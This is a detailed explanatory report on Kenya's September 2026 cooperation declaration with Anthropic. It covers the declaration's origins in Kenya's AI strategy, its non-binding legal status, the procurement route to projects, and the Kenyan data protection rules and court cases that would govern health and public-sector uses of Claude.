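# Kenya's agreement with Anthropic on responsible AI

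## How Kenya and Anthropic came to an agreement

On 22 September 2026, the government of Kenya and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a Joint Declaration on AI in New York, alongside the United Nations General Assembly. The declaration covers skills, research, public-sector uses, AI safety and evaluation, education and health. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026), it is an umbrella framework under which ministries and agencies can later negotiate specific programmes with the company. At the time of the signing, Kenya already had an eighteen-month-old national AI strategy and an ambassador dedicated solely to technology.

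### Claude and how an institution gets it

A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of written language from an enormous amount of text and produces new text in reply to what a user types. Typical tasks include translating, summarising and drafting, and the best current models also write software and work through long assignments with little supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the few companies that build frontier models. Kenya's agreement is with Anthropic, although the headline of Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* names Claude.

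A ministry, hospital or university can buy app licences, which let employees type questions and upload documents through a browser or phone. This requires no programmers. The institution can also use an application programming interface, or API, through which its own software sends text to the model over the internet and shows users the reply. A health ministry could use an API to run a chatbot on its own website, and a mother asking about a child's fever might never learn whose model wrote the answer. Suppliers usually charge for an API by the amount of text processed, and they often donate access as credits, which are prepaid use. Rwanda, which reached its own agreement with Anthropic in February 2026, has both kinds of access. Digital Watch's *Rwanda and Anthropic sign AI partnership* lists 2,000 licences for educators and API credits for government developers.

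Under either arrangement, Claude stays on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs. The customer pays to use the model but never holds a copy, and whatever staff or citizens type goes to those computers.

### What Anthropic sells, and what it gives away

Anthropic earns its money by selling that access to individuals, companies and public bodies. It also offers versions of Claude for particular users, such as Claude for Small Business, Claude for Teachers and Claude Science, a workbench for researchers. It is legally a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. Kelly (2025) describes that purpose as the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

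Elizabeth Kelly heads Beneficial Deployments, the Anthropic team that dealt with Kenya. According to a short Concordia biography, she was previously the founding director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government office that tested advanced AI systems and studied their risks. Her team works in global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education. Anthropic argues in *Beneficial Deployments* that AI could do a great deal of good in these fields but that the market alone is unlikely to deliver it. Partners, who include nonprofits, universities and governments, get Claude free or at a discount, along with help from Anthropic's technical staff. The team also makes resources that outsiders can use with any model, such as public health datasets and evaluations, which are structured tests of a system's abilities, reliability and safety.

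Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have announced $200 million over four years for work in the same four fields. That figure includes grant money, Claude credits and technical support, so not all of it is cash.

All of this is Anthropic's description of itself. The company concedes that the projects are new and that many of their effects will take time to appear. Discounts also serve an ordinary commercial purpose, since an institution that trains its staff and builds its software around Claude is likely to become a paying customer later.

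### Kenya's technology envoy

Philip Thigo is Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology. Much of his diplomatic work concerns companies and international bodies that write rules for technology. The Internet Governance Forum's *Ambassador Philip Thigo* describes the post as the first of its kind in Africa. According to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the post is in the Executive Office of the President, so Thigo does not answer to the ministry that runs Kenya's digital policy.

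Kenya was active in AI diplomacy well before it talked to Anthropic. In December 2025 it steered a resolution linking AI governance to environmental protection through the UN Environment Assembly, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced out the references to AI systems' water and energy use. Thigo also represented Kenya, the only African member, at the launch of an international network of AI safety institutes, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* recounts, so he and Kelly had a subject in common before they discussed an agreement.

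Thigo told The Standard that Kenya was "moving from being merely a user to a creator of technology". The national strategy has the same goal.

### The Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030

The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy launched the strategy in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, a date that comes from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, the organisation that ran the drafting project. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) rests on three pillars:

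- AI digital infrastructure, which means faster networks, green power and local computing capacity, including three AI-capable data centres within five years.
- Data, which means rules for managing and sharing it securely, and training datasets that reflect Kenya's own population and conditions.
- AI research and innovation, which means models and products that Kenyans develop and then sell.

Governance, talent development, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion support the pillars as four "enablers".

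The strategy names eight priority sectors: healthcare, education, agriculture, public service delivery, security, small businesses, the creative sector and sustainability. A later summary, the OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), adds financial services. The government had already identified some uses for language models. In health, it was considering a chatbot to answer questions about pregnancy and childbirth in local languages. In education, it wanted tutoring systems and multilingual training for teachers, and in agriculture, it wanted existing advice turned into audio in farmers' own languages. Public offices would get multilingual assistants. A supplier of language models was an obvious partner for most of these uses.

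The strategy reports that Kenyans want to be "not just consumers but also producers" of AI, and one of its goals is for the country to become a net exporter of AI technology. A "local first" principle gives priority to Kenyan talent and solutions. The reasons are partly economic, since a country that falls behind may lose its best engineers to jobs abroad, and partly about control, since foreign systems may not suit Kenyan needs. Kenya already relies heavily on foreign data centres, which the strategy treats as a risk to privacy and national security. The public consultations also found widespread worry about "data colonialism", the extraction of a poorer country's data by big technology companies.

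An agreement with Anthropic fits only part of this programme, because access to Claude does not give Kenya its own model or data centre. But the strategy does call for outside help with training, which runs from basic programming in schools to specialised university training. It relies on technology firms and foreign institutions to speed up both teaching and job placements. The strategy also expects government to buy AI early, to create a market that local firms can serve. By the strategy's own standard, what Kenyans learn to build and test for themselves matters more than the number of Claude licences in Kenyan offices.

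The strategy is not legally binding, as the lawyers at Inside Privacy point out. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the funding required, as distinct from funding secured, at 152 billion shillings (roughly US$1.2 billion) over five years. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) credits Kenya with leading sub-Saharan Africa in developing AI solutions but finds that the lack of responsive regulation holds back adoption. In April 2026, the OECD's entry, supplied by Kenya's own contact point, listed an evaluation as planned but not yet done.

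### From the strategy to the signing

Kenya also approached OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and competes with Anthropic. In June 2026 President William Ruto met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and in a statement afterwards mentioned "potential collaboration". TechCabal's *What Ruto’s meeting with Sam Altman tells us about Kenya’s AI ambitions* (2026) noted that the statement contained no agreement, investment figure or timeline, and that the phrase could cover anything from a few online workshops to a permanent office.

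At about the same time, the US government gave foreign customers a reason to be careful with American models. Kerry (2026) wrote for the Brookings Institution on 1 July that the Trump administration had directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the government removed the export controls on Fable that same week. Kenya's strategy had listed export controls among the threats to its plans, but it was referring to chips and other hardware. These events showed that the US government could also cut off a Kenyan ministry's access to a model it depended on, with little notice.

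Thigo's meeting with Anthropic in Silicon Valley followed within weeks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, took part, and so did Kelly. Lusige (2026), in *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*, reported on 24 July that the talks had identified these priorities:

- healthcare
- education and "learner pathways", roughly the routes that take a student through training and towards work
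- AI skills for public servants
- "executive AI fluency and foresight", which presumably means that senior officials should understand the technology well enough to decide where to use it
- research on African priorities and real-world uses

The participants also agreed that a partnership should start from local conditions, involve existing local institutions and innovators, and define the problem before anyone deploys a technology. Thigo wrote afterwards that Kenya could help shape "a different model for working with frontier AI companies". The report relies heavily on his account and gives no budget, named programme or date. On paper, the meeting had produced little more than Ruto's meeting with Altman.

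In their July list of priorities, Kenya and Anthropic settled on the parts of Kenya's strategy that Anthropic was already equipped to support. Health and education are priority sectors in the strategy, and Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team already works in both. Training civil servants falls under the strategy's plans for talent. The list leaves out data centres and agriculture. The strategy includes several uses for AI in agriculture, but agriculture is not one of the team's four fields.

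Thigo kept pressing the point about skills at home. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he told a Nairobi radio programme on 17 August that jobs would be lost to AI and that training was not enough, because skilled people also had to build things of economic value. The same article cites a survey that ranked Kenya first among the countries it covered for recent AI use, at 97.5 per cent of respondents aged 16 and above. This figure does not represent the whole population, because the polling firm, GWI, surveys people who are online, and Kenya's strategy put internet penetration at 40.8 per cent in March 2024. It does suggest that Kenyans with internet access were already using AI without waiting for their government to introduce it.

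Kenya then reached two agreements at almost the same time. On 21 September, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution* that Kenya had signed a separate five-year framework with the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, to apply data and AI to policy. Its first project is monitoring El Niño, the Pacific warming pattern that disrupts rainfall.

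Kenya and Anthropic signed the agreement on 22 September. Capital FM reported that Korir Sing'Oei, the Principal Secretary for Foreign Affairs, signed for Kenya and Kelly signed for the company, with Thigo and Courtney O'Donnell, Anthropic's Global Impact Lead, as witnesses. The agreement kept most of the July priorities in some form. AI safety had been a principle for designing systems in July, but was now an area of cooperation, together with evaluation. Thigo said the partnership would help Kenya "build local AI expertise". The ministry responsible for the national AI strategy did not sign the agreement, which Kenya had negotiated through its diplomats. The Ministry of Foreign and Diaspora Affairs and the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary are to guide the work that follows.

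## What the declaration says and how it becomes projects

Neither Kenya nor Anthropic appears to have published the text of the Joint Declaration that Korir Sing'Oei and Elizabeth Kelly signed in New York, and no statement from Kenya's foreign ministry has been found. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page, which lists such announcements, has no entry for Kenya dated between 18 September and 27 October. That proves little, because the page also omits the memorandum Anthropic signed with Singapore on 14 October.

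Outsiders therefore know the contents only from press reports. The fullest, from Capital FM, paraphrases several clauses. Bwire (2026), in *Kenya Signs AI Cooperation Deal with Anthropic*, adds some detail about how projects should grow but attributes it to unnamed officials, so that detail may not be in the declaration.

Kenya was more open about an earlier AI agreement. In April 2024 its digital ministry agreed a statement with the United States on AI, data flows and digital skills, and the *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* is on the U.S. Department of Commerce's website. Kenyan citizens can request the Joint Declaration under Article 35 of the constitution, which gives them a right to information that the state holds, although the Access to Information Act of 2016 lets an office refuse on certain grounds.

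### The areas of cooperation

Capital FM lists five areas:

- "AI skills and capacity building". The report does not specify whose skills, though Nyambura's headline mentions the public sector.
- Research, with no subject or institution attached.
- "Responsible public-sector applications", meaning AI that government offices use in their own work or in serving the public.
- "AI safety and evaluation". Bwire describes this as assessing the safety and performance of advanced AI systems.
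- "Locally relevant AI use cases" in education and health. A use case is a specific job for which someone might use the technology, such as marking essays.

The reports differ in how firmly they describe the plans for education and health. Capital FM says the cooperation "will cover" both, while Bwire writes that the two sides will "explore" applications there. Without the declaration's text, outsiders cannot tell which wording is closer to the original, and the difference matters to a hospital or school hoping for a project.

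The public-sector item is the broadest on the list. Neither the July priorities nor this list includes agriculture, but an advice service for farmers run by the agriculture ministry would arguably qualify as a public-sector application. So would services for tax, land records or business permits. The list therefore excludes very little, and a ministry cannot tell from it which projects Anthropic would support.

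Capital FM also reports a wider aim of strengthening African capacity to take part in developing, evaluating and governing advanced AI. This is close to the national strategy's ambition for Kenyans to produce AI as well as use it. But developing a frontier model is far beyond anything in the five areas. Evaluation is a more realistic place to start, since a Kenyan university can test a model it did not build.

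### What a joint declaration can bind anyone to

Lawyers judge a document's legal force by who the parties are and whether they meant to take on legal obligations, not by its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China, for example, is a treaty, and both governments registered it with the United Nations.

Kenya's agreement with Anthropic is not a treaty, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, and Anthropic is a company. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar question in 1952, when Britain argued that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two governments. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

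The declaration therefore does not need the parliamentary approval that Kenyan law requires before the country ratifies a treaty. The United States is not a party to it, so if the US government again ordered Anthropic to withhold a model from foreigners, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the declaration would give Kenya no legal claim against that government.

The declaration most closely resembles a memorandum of understanding, which records what two sides intend to do together, often with a fixed term and named contacts, and is usually non-binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes the Technology Prosperity Deals between the United States and four allies as non-binding agreements signed as memorandums of understanding. Anthropic has also signed memorandums with Rwanda and Singapore. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models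 for safety* that the company pledged in the Singapore memorandum to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. That pledge is still modest, but it is easier to check than a promise of "research".

A procurement contract is different in kind, because it obliges a supplier to deliver something specific for a price.

| Form | Usual parties | What it can bind them to |
|---|---|---|
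| Treaty | States | Obligations under international law, which later governments inherit |
| Memorandum of understanding | Governments, agencies, companies or universities | Usually nothing enforceable, except clauses that the parties write as binding, often on confidentiality |
| Joint declaration with a company | A government and a company | Usually a public commitment to cooperate; any enforceable duty depends on the wording |
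| Procurement contract | A public body and a supplier | Delivery, price, quality of service and remedies that either side can pursue in court |

None of the press reports states whether the Joint Declaration is binding. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, and Capital FM both call it a cooperation framework. Kenyan contract law follows the English common law, under which a court asks whether both sides intended to be bound and whether the terms are certain enough to apply. The areas of cooperation, such as AI skills, are probably too vague to pass the second test. Individual clauses, such as one on confidentiality, could still be binding, but only the text would show whether it contains any.

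The declaration can still matter without being enforceable. A ministry that wants to work with Anthropic can cite it as evidence that the government has approved the idea in principle, and Anthropic has a recognised way to approach the Kenyan state. Either side would also do some damage to its own reputation by abandoning the declaration.

### From the umbrella framework to a working service

The foreign ministry and the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary, whose duties include coordinating work across ministries, will guide any programmes developed under the umbrella framework. According to Capital FM, they are to work with "relevant government institutions", which should include the digital ministry that wrote the AI strategy.

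The two guiding offices can introduce people, settle overlaps and stop a bad proposal. They are poorly suited to running a service and cannot simply spend another ministry's money. A principal secretary, the senior civil servant in a Kenyan department, normally answers for that department's budget, so Sing'Oei's signature does not commit the health or education budget. Each programme needs an institution willing to pay for staff, equipment and eventually the model.

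Officials cited by Bwire say Anthropic will develop projects with Kenyan institutions, with the aim of building local technical capacity before successful applications expand. Neither side has published a procedure for reaching that stage. Together, the press reports and Kenya's procurement law suggest that the likely order is a ministry's proposal, a separate agreement, a pilot and then expansion.

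The following hypothetical example illustrates the steps. Neither Kenya nor Anthropic has announced such a project, and all the figures are invented. Suppose the civil registry, which issues birth certificates, finds that many people visit a Huduma Centre (a one-stop office for government services) twice because they brought the wrong papers the first time. The registry proposes an assistant that runs on Claude and explains the requirements in Swahili, English and Dholuo. It first counts the wasted visits, because without that number nobody could later tell whether the assistant had helped.

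Once the coordinating offices agree, the registry and Anthropic negotiate a separate agreement. It sets out how many free credits the registry gets and for how long, who may see the questions citizens type, who owns the test results and what happens when the credits run out. The declaration provides that Kenyan law governs any use of government data in such a programme. Unlike the declaration, the separate agreement would need obligations precise enough to enforce.

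The pilot runs in two centres for 60 working days. A Kenyan university writes several hundred test questions, including awkward cases such as a child born at home or a parent without an identity card, and checks the assistant's answers against the registry's rules. A Kenyan software firm builds the screen that visitors use and connects it to Claude through the API.

Claude itself is free, but the registry has to pay the software firm, so procurement rules already apply at this point. Article 227 of the constitution requires public bodies to buy goods and services through a system that is fair, equitable, transparent, competitive and cost-effective. The Public Procurement and Asset Disposal Act of 2015 makes open tendering the normal method and allows simpler ones, such as collecting a few quotations, for small purchases. This job might well be small enough for quotations.

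The larger purchase comes when the pilot expands. If each of the two centres handles 400 questions a day for 60 days, the pilot produces 48,000 questions. At an assumed two shillings per answer, Anthropic is giving away 96,000 shillings' worth of service. At the same rates, fifty centres open 250 days a year would handle 5 million questions, and the answers would cost 10 million shillings, or just under US$80,000. The registry would then need a budget line and, normally, a tender.

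That tender has to be open to Anthropic's competitors. Under the 2015 Act, public bodies must describe what they need by its performance and avoid naming a brand unless there is no other precise way to describe it, in which case they must accept equivalents. The registry would therefore ask for an assistant that answers a given share of its test questions correctly in three languages, at a given speed and cost. OpenAI could bid, and so could a Nairobi firm running a model that anyone can download. If the registry owns the university's test questions, it could use them to evaluate every bidder in the same way. A losing bidder could challenge the award before the Public Procurement Administrative Review Board.

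The Act permits direct procurement, which means buying from one chosen supplier without open competition, when only that supplier can provide the service and no reasonable alternative exists. It also permits this when a public body needs more of something it has already procured and a different product would be incompatible. An official might try to use the second ground after a successful pilot with Claude, but the argument would be weak if the registry had received the pilot as a gift and never bought anything. The Act forbids using direct procurement to avoid competition.

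An exemption for purchases under bilateral agreements between Kenya and a foreign government, agency or "entity" raises a harder question, because someone could argue that Anthropic is a foreign entity and that the Joint Declaration is such an agreement. That would be an aggressive reading, because the reported declaration contains no purchase and leaves programmes to later negotiation. A ministry that relied on it would also have to explain how the resulting purchase satisfied Article 227. It is therefore safer to treat the declaration as having no effect on how the government buys.

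### What the parties have not disclosed

No report gives a budget. Diarra (2026), in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet*, counts two cooperation papers from that week, dated 21 and 22 September, and finds no money attached to either. The article also describes the national AI strategy as unfunded. If that is right, a ministry cannot assume the strategy will fund what the declaration encourages.

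Anthropic publishes figures when it has made a firm commitment elsewhere. On 8 October it announced $150 million over three years for the Genesis Mission, a US federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research, and on 27 October it announced a 40 per cent discount for US government customers. That it gave no comparable figure for Kenya suggests that the two sides had not settled one by the time they signed. This is not conclusive, because Anthropic gave no figure for Singapore either, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*.

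The reports also don't give the declaration's duration. Kenya's framework with the Hoover Institution runs for five years, and the Government of Rwanda announced a three-year term for its memorandum with Anthropic. An open-ended declaration can lapse unnoticed because the two sides never have to decide whether it was worth having.

Several other gaps affect what Kenya can expect:

- Licences and credits. No report states how many people would get Claude, which version they would use, or what they would pay after any free period.
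- Exclusivity. Nothing suggests that Kenya has promised to work only with Anthropic, and such a promise would sit badly with competitive procurement. President Ruto had met the head of OpenAI three months earlier.
- Targets. There is no published number of civil servants to train, services to improve or models to test.
- Publication of results. No one has said whether Kenya or Anthropic must release the findings of a pilot, including one that fails.

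The last gap may be the most important for judging the agreement later. Both parties have reasons to publicise a success, and a ministry that has praised a project has little incentive to report that it saved no time. A clause in each separate agreement requiring results to be published would easily fix this. Disclosure is somewhat better for contracts, because the Access to Information Act requires public bodies to publish basic details of those they sign, including the supplier's name and the sum, though a free pilot might have no sum to publish.

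### The first visible contact after the signing

By early December 2026, no Kenyan ministry appears to have announced a programme under the declaration. The clearest contact since the declaration was about health. On 21 November, Kenya's Ministry of Health reported that Ouma Oluga, the Principal Secretary for Medical Services, had met Anne Stake, who leads Anthropic's global health team, at its Nairobi headquarters. They discussed using AI to support clinical decisions, track disease and make diagnosis more efficient, and keeping any such use in line with Kenya's AI in Health Strategy, particularly on data sovereignty and security.

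The ministry called the meeting a courtesy call. Its press release does not mention the Joint Declaration and announces no project, money or date, so the visit is hard to describe as implementation. The visit does fit the expected order, in which Anthropic's specialists talk to a ministry before anyone drafts a proposal. It also moves the discussion from diplomats to the officials who would have to use the technology.

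During the visit, Stake met healthcare workers and county health teams in Machakos and Nairobi. Those meetings may matter more than the one at headquarters, because Kenya's constitution makes county governments responsible for local health facilities, with their own budgets and staff. Capital FM's account of the umbrella framework mentions only ministries, departments and agencies. A project in a Machakos clinic would therefore probably need the county's agreement as well as the ministry's, and if the county paid for it, the county would have to run the procurement.

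## Which Kenyan laws govern the data

Capital FM reports that under the Joint Declaration, Kenyan law, including its rules on data protection, cybersecurity and the public sector, governs any access to, processing of or use of data in future programmes. The declaration also preserves Kenya's authority over its public data and the duty of government institutions to protect personal and sensitive information. A clinic in Machakos that used Claude would have to follow Kenyan data law even if the declaration had not mentioned it.

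These clauses refer to other law and set no rules of their own, so their value depends on what that law requires. Article 31 of the constitution protects privacy, and the *Data Protection Act* (2019) is the main statute that implements it. The *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) supply most of the practical detail. Kenya Law, the state's legal publisher, has the current text of the Act and the regulations.

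### What the Act requires

The Act covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who could be identified, directly or indirectly. It binds organisations based in Kenya and foreign ones that process the data of people located there, so Anthropic cannot avoid it by keeping its computers abroad. Its duties fall on the data controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the data processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

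Anyone who processes personal data needs a lawful basis. Consent is one, but a public authority can usually rely instead on its need for the data to carry out its task, so a ministry would seldom have to ask citizens before using their files in its own offices. It would still have to collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than it needs and avoid reusing the data in ways incompatible with that purpose.

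The Act's list of sensitive data includes health, ethnicity, belief and biometrics, as well as property details, marital status and the names of a person's parents and children. A school register or a land file can therefore count as sensitive, along with a medical record. Only a health care provider, someone working under its responsibility or someone with a legal duty of secrecy may process health data. For children's data, the controller normally needs a parent's or guardian's consent, which any school project with Claude would have to plan for.

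Risky projects need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of what the project will do with people's data, whether that use is necessary, and how the project will limit harm. The regulations list the triggers, which include sensitive data, children's data, large-scale processing and innovative technology. Almost any public service built on Claude would meet at least one. The organisation submits the assessment to the Data Protection Commissioner, the independent regulator, sixty days before the project starts. If the Commissioner doesn't respond in that time, the regulations treat the assessment as approved, so a project can go ahead without review if the regulator is overworked.

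People also have a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Even then, the organisation must tell the person in writing, and the person can ask for a new decision that is not purely automated. The regulations count a decision as automated only if no human takes any part in it, so having an official approve a hundred of the model's refusals an hour might be enough to avoid the rule.

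### A clinic sends patient notes to a model abroad

Suppose a public clinic wants Claude to turn its doctors' notes into referral letters. A Nairobi software firm builds the tool, which sends each note through the API to computers in the United States.

The clinic, or the county government that runs it, is the controller because it decides what the notes are for. The software firm is a processor. Anthropic is a further processor, and the regulations require the clinic to authorise its involvement before the firm brings it in. The firm must then bind Anthropic to the same kind of contract and answers to the clinic if Anthropic breaks it. If Anthropic used the notes in a way the clinic had not instructed, the Act would treat it as a controller for that use, and it would need its own lawful basis.

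The clinic should first ask whether it can make the notes anonymous, because anonymous notes are not personal data and fall outside the Act. Deleting names is not enough if the village, the job and a rare diagnosis still identify the patient. Replacing names with codes that the clinic can reverse also leaves the notes within the Act. Doctors' notes contain many identifying details, so the clinic should assume that it cannot make them anonymous.

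The processing then needs a lawful basis. Writing referrals is part of a public clinic's task, and a health care provider remains responsible for the work. Sensitive data also needs a ground from a shorter list, most likely carrying out the controller's own obligations.

The clinic might try to claim an exemption instead, because the Act exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest". Officials could interpret that phrase broadly, but the regulations narrow it for health. A provider may collect information to treat someone, but may disclose it only if several conditions are met, including that the patient cannot give consent and that the recipient is a "responsible person" for the patient. That term seems to mean a relative or guardian, not a software company. An exempt body must still follow the basic principles on lawfulness, minimal collection, accuracy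 and security.

The impact assessment comes next because the notes are sensitive and the technology is new. It adds at least sixty days to the timetable, unless the Commissioner replies sooner.

The rules on transferring data abroad are the hardest to meet. For ordinary personal data, the clinic could argue that the transfer was necessary for a matter of public interest, but transferring sensitive data requires both the patient's consent and confirmation of appropriate safeguards. The regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, interprets this to mean that the consent must be explicit in its *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026).

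Consent does not count if the patient would suffer for refusing. The clinic must still treat people who say no, and a doctor must write their letters the old way. Staff must explain the risks in terms patients understand, either aloud or with a recording. Patients can change their minds later. In a clinic that sees 80 people in a morning, getting consent may take longer than writing the letters did.

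As for safeguards, the regulations accept several routes, most of which do not suit this case:

- The destination has ratified the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection. The United States is not a member of the union.
- The destination has a reciprocal data protection agreement with Kenya.
- The sender and recipient belong to the same corporate group and share binding rules.
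- The Commissioner has decided that the destination protects data adequately.
- A legal instrument binds the recipient to protection essentially equivalent to Kenya's.

Without an adequacy decision or reciprocal agreement covering the United States, the clinic would have to rely on a contract.

Kenya allows health records to be hosted abroad, but for certain purposes the regulations require an organisation either to process the data in Kenya or to keep at least one "serving copy" in a Kenyan data centre. These purposes include primary and secondary health care and basic education, so the rule covers both sectors named in the declaration. In the guidance note's example, a hospital whose records system runs on servers in another country complies by keeping an accurate, current copy in Kenya. The clinic could do the same, although an ordinary office computer would probably not count as a data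 centre.

A doctor reads, corrects and signs each letter, so Claude makes no decisions on its own. It would if the clinic let it choose which patients to refer.

### What the contract must cover

The Act requires a written contract requiring the processor to act only on the controller's instructions. The regulations specify what else the contract must contain, and the guidance note goes further on transfers.

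| Subject | What Kenyan rules require | What the clinic could write |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Processing only on the controller's instructions | Anthropic uses the notes only to produce letters |
| Retention | No longer than reasonably necessary; deletion or return at the end, as the controller decides | A fixed number of days, including logs and backups |
| Training | No incompatible reuse; commercial use needs express consent or legal authority | No training or product improvement with notes or letters |
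| Onward transfer | No further transfer abroad without authorisation | A list of permitted countries and subcontractors |
| Inspection | A right for the controller to audit and inspect | Independent audit reports, and access if they raise doubts |
| Breaches | The processor tells the controller within 48 hours where practicable; the controller tells the Commissioner within 72 | A named contact at each organisation |

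The Act does not mention training AI models, so the prohibition has to come from its general rules. A patient gave the notes for treatment, and improving a company's product is a different purpose. The guidance note addresses the question most directly, because it prohibits onward transfers for the recipient's own purposes, including product improvement. Read strictly, this covers passing the data to someone else but might not cover the recipient using it internally for those purposes. The contract should prohibit that too, because a company can delete a stored note but cannot readily remove one patient's details from a model trained on them.

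In 2025 Anthropic's standard commercial terms barred it from training models on customers' content. It normally deleted text sent through the API within 30 days, kept material longer if it appeared to break the company's usage rules, and offered some customers an arrangement with no routine storage. Those terms did not protect notes that a nurse pasted into a personal account, and that year Anthropic began training on personal users' chats if they allowed it. Suppliers revise their standard terms, and a donated service may come with different ones. The clinic should check the version in force when it signs and write the limits on training and storage into its own contract.

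A health project must also comply with the Digital Health Act of 2023, which sets its own rules for collecting, storing, processing and exchanging health data (LEX Africa, 2026).

### What the regulator can do

The Commissioner can investigate without a complaint, summon witnesses, audit systems and order an organisation to fix a breach. For a service that runs abroad, the Commissioner's strongest power is probably to prohibit or suspend a data transfer, because that would cut off the service at once.

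Fines are weaker because the Act caps them at 5 million shillings or, for a business, 1 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The maximum under one penalty notice is therefore just under US$39,000, a small sum for Anthropic. Ignoring an enforcement notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, though a Kenyan court would have difficulty applying that to managers in San Francisco.

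People who suffer damage, including distress, are entitled to compensation. The regulator says it has handled more than 9,000 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026). *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the High Court set aside an award against a clinic that had not received a hearing. The complaint goes back to the regulator in January 2027. The judge also observed that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages, which casts doubt on its other compensation orders. If other judges agree, patients may have to sue for compensation, which few could afford.

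The Act gives each Commissioner a single six-year term, and Immaculate Kassait was leaving the post in November. The president will nominate her successor, the National Assembly will vote on the nominee, and the new Commissioner will review the government's own AI projects.

### The Kenya–US health agreement in court

Kenyan judges have already dealt with an agreement with promises like those in the Joint Declaration. On 4 December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a health cooperation framework covering HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, maternal health and disease outbreaks. Kamau (2026), in *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect*, values it at US$1.6 billion over five years. According to JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), its articles protect Kenya's sovereignty and ownership of the data, and provide that Kenyan law prevails if it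 conflicts with US law. The promise that Kenyan law prevails is firmer than anything in the reported text of the Joint Declaration.

The consumer federation Cofek challenged the Kenya–US health agreement in the High Court, arguing that Kenya would lose control of the data once it left the country and that the government had bypassed the safeguards in the Data Protection Act and the health statutes. Mwakilishi's *Court Suspends Kenya–US Health Agreement over Data Privacy Concerns* (2025) reported that by 11 December the court had issued conservatory orders, which freeze matters until a full hearing. Senator Okiya Omtatah had filed a separate petition. On 19 December, the court again issued orders blocking the agreement.

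Part of the dispute is about what the Americans would receive. Afriwise's legal analysis, *High Court Temporarily Restrains Implementation of Kenya–US Health Framework*, describes aggregate, de-identified data, but also says the foreign side would have access to Kenya's own health information systems. A count of malaria cases by county identifies nobody, but a person who can log in to the system that produced it may be able to see much more, depending on how the ministry sets up the account.

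The Court of Appeal lifted the 19 December orders on 12 May 2026, and the Treasury announced in June that the partnership was going ahead. The judges gave their reasons in October. According to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026), they weighed the risks of proceeding against the harm of interrupting treatment, which the government said would affect about 1.4 million people. They reasoned that some patients might die, which no later ruling could undo, and noted that no court had yet found the framework unconstitutional.

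They did not decide whether its data terms protect privacy well enough, and the objections about public finance, the counties' powers and Parliament's role also remain open. On 25 November, while the privacy case continued, the US envoy Carla Benini maintained that the patient data is anonymised (The Rio Times, *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal*, 2026).

A programme with Anthropic could not count on the same treatment. The health framework survived the interim stage because it pays for medicines that people take every day. A judge asked to suspend a tool that drafts letters would have much less reason to refuse. A clause promising to respect Kenyan law would not rebut a petitioner's claim that the project was breaking it.

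The case of Rology, a company that used AI and remote radiologists to read scans for Kenyan hospitals, is closer in subject. In June 2026 the High Court suspended its operations until it complied with Kenya's digital health and data protection laws (Gitonga, 2026, *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures*). The company had told the court that it had served more than 60,000 patients and supported 40 public facilities. The court also found that state regulators had failed to make Rology comply, according to Mwanaspoti's *Court freezes AI-powered radiology platform over patient safety, privacy fears*. TechTrendsKE's *Rology's Suspension Brings Kenya's Health-Tech Oversight Into Focus* (2026) interprets the judgment as a sign that courts can step in before anyone proves harm. The case suggests that a county considering Claude should not rely on an official's approval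 or a large number of users in place of the registrations and assessments.

### An AI bill and a data deal with Europe

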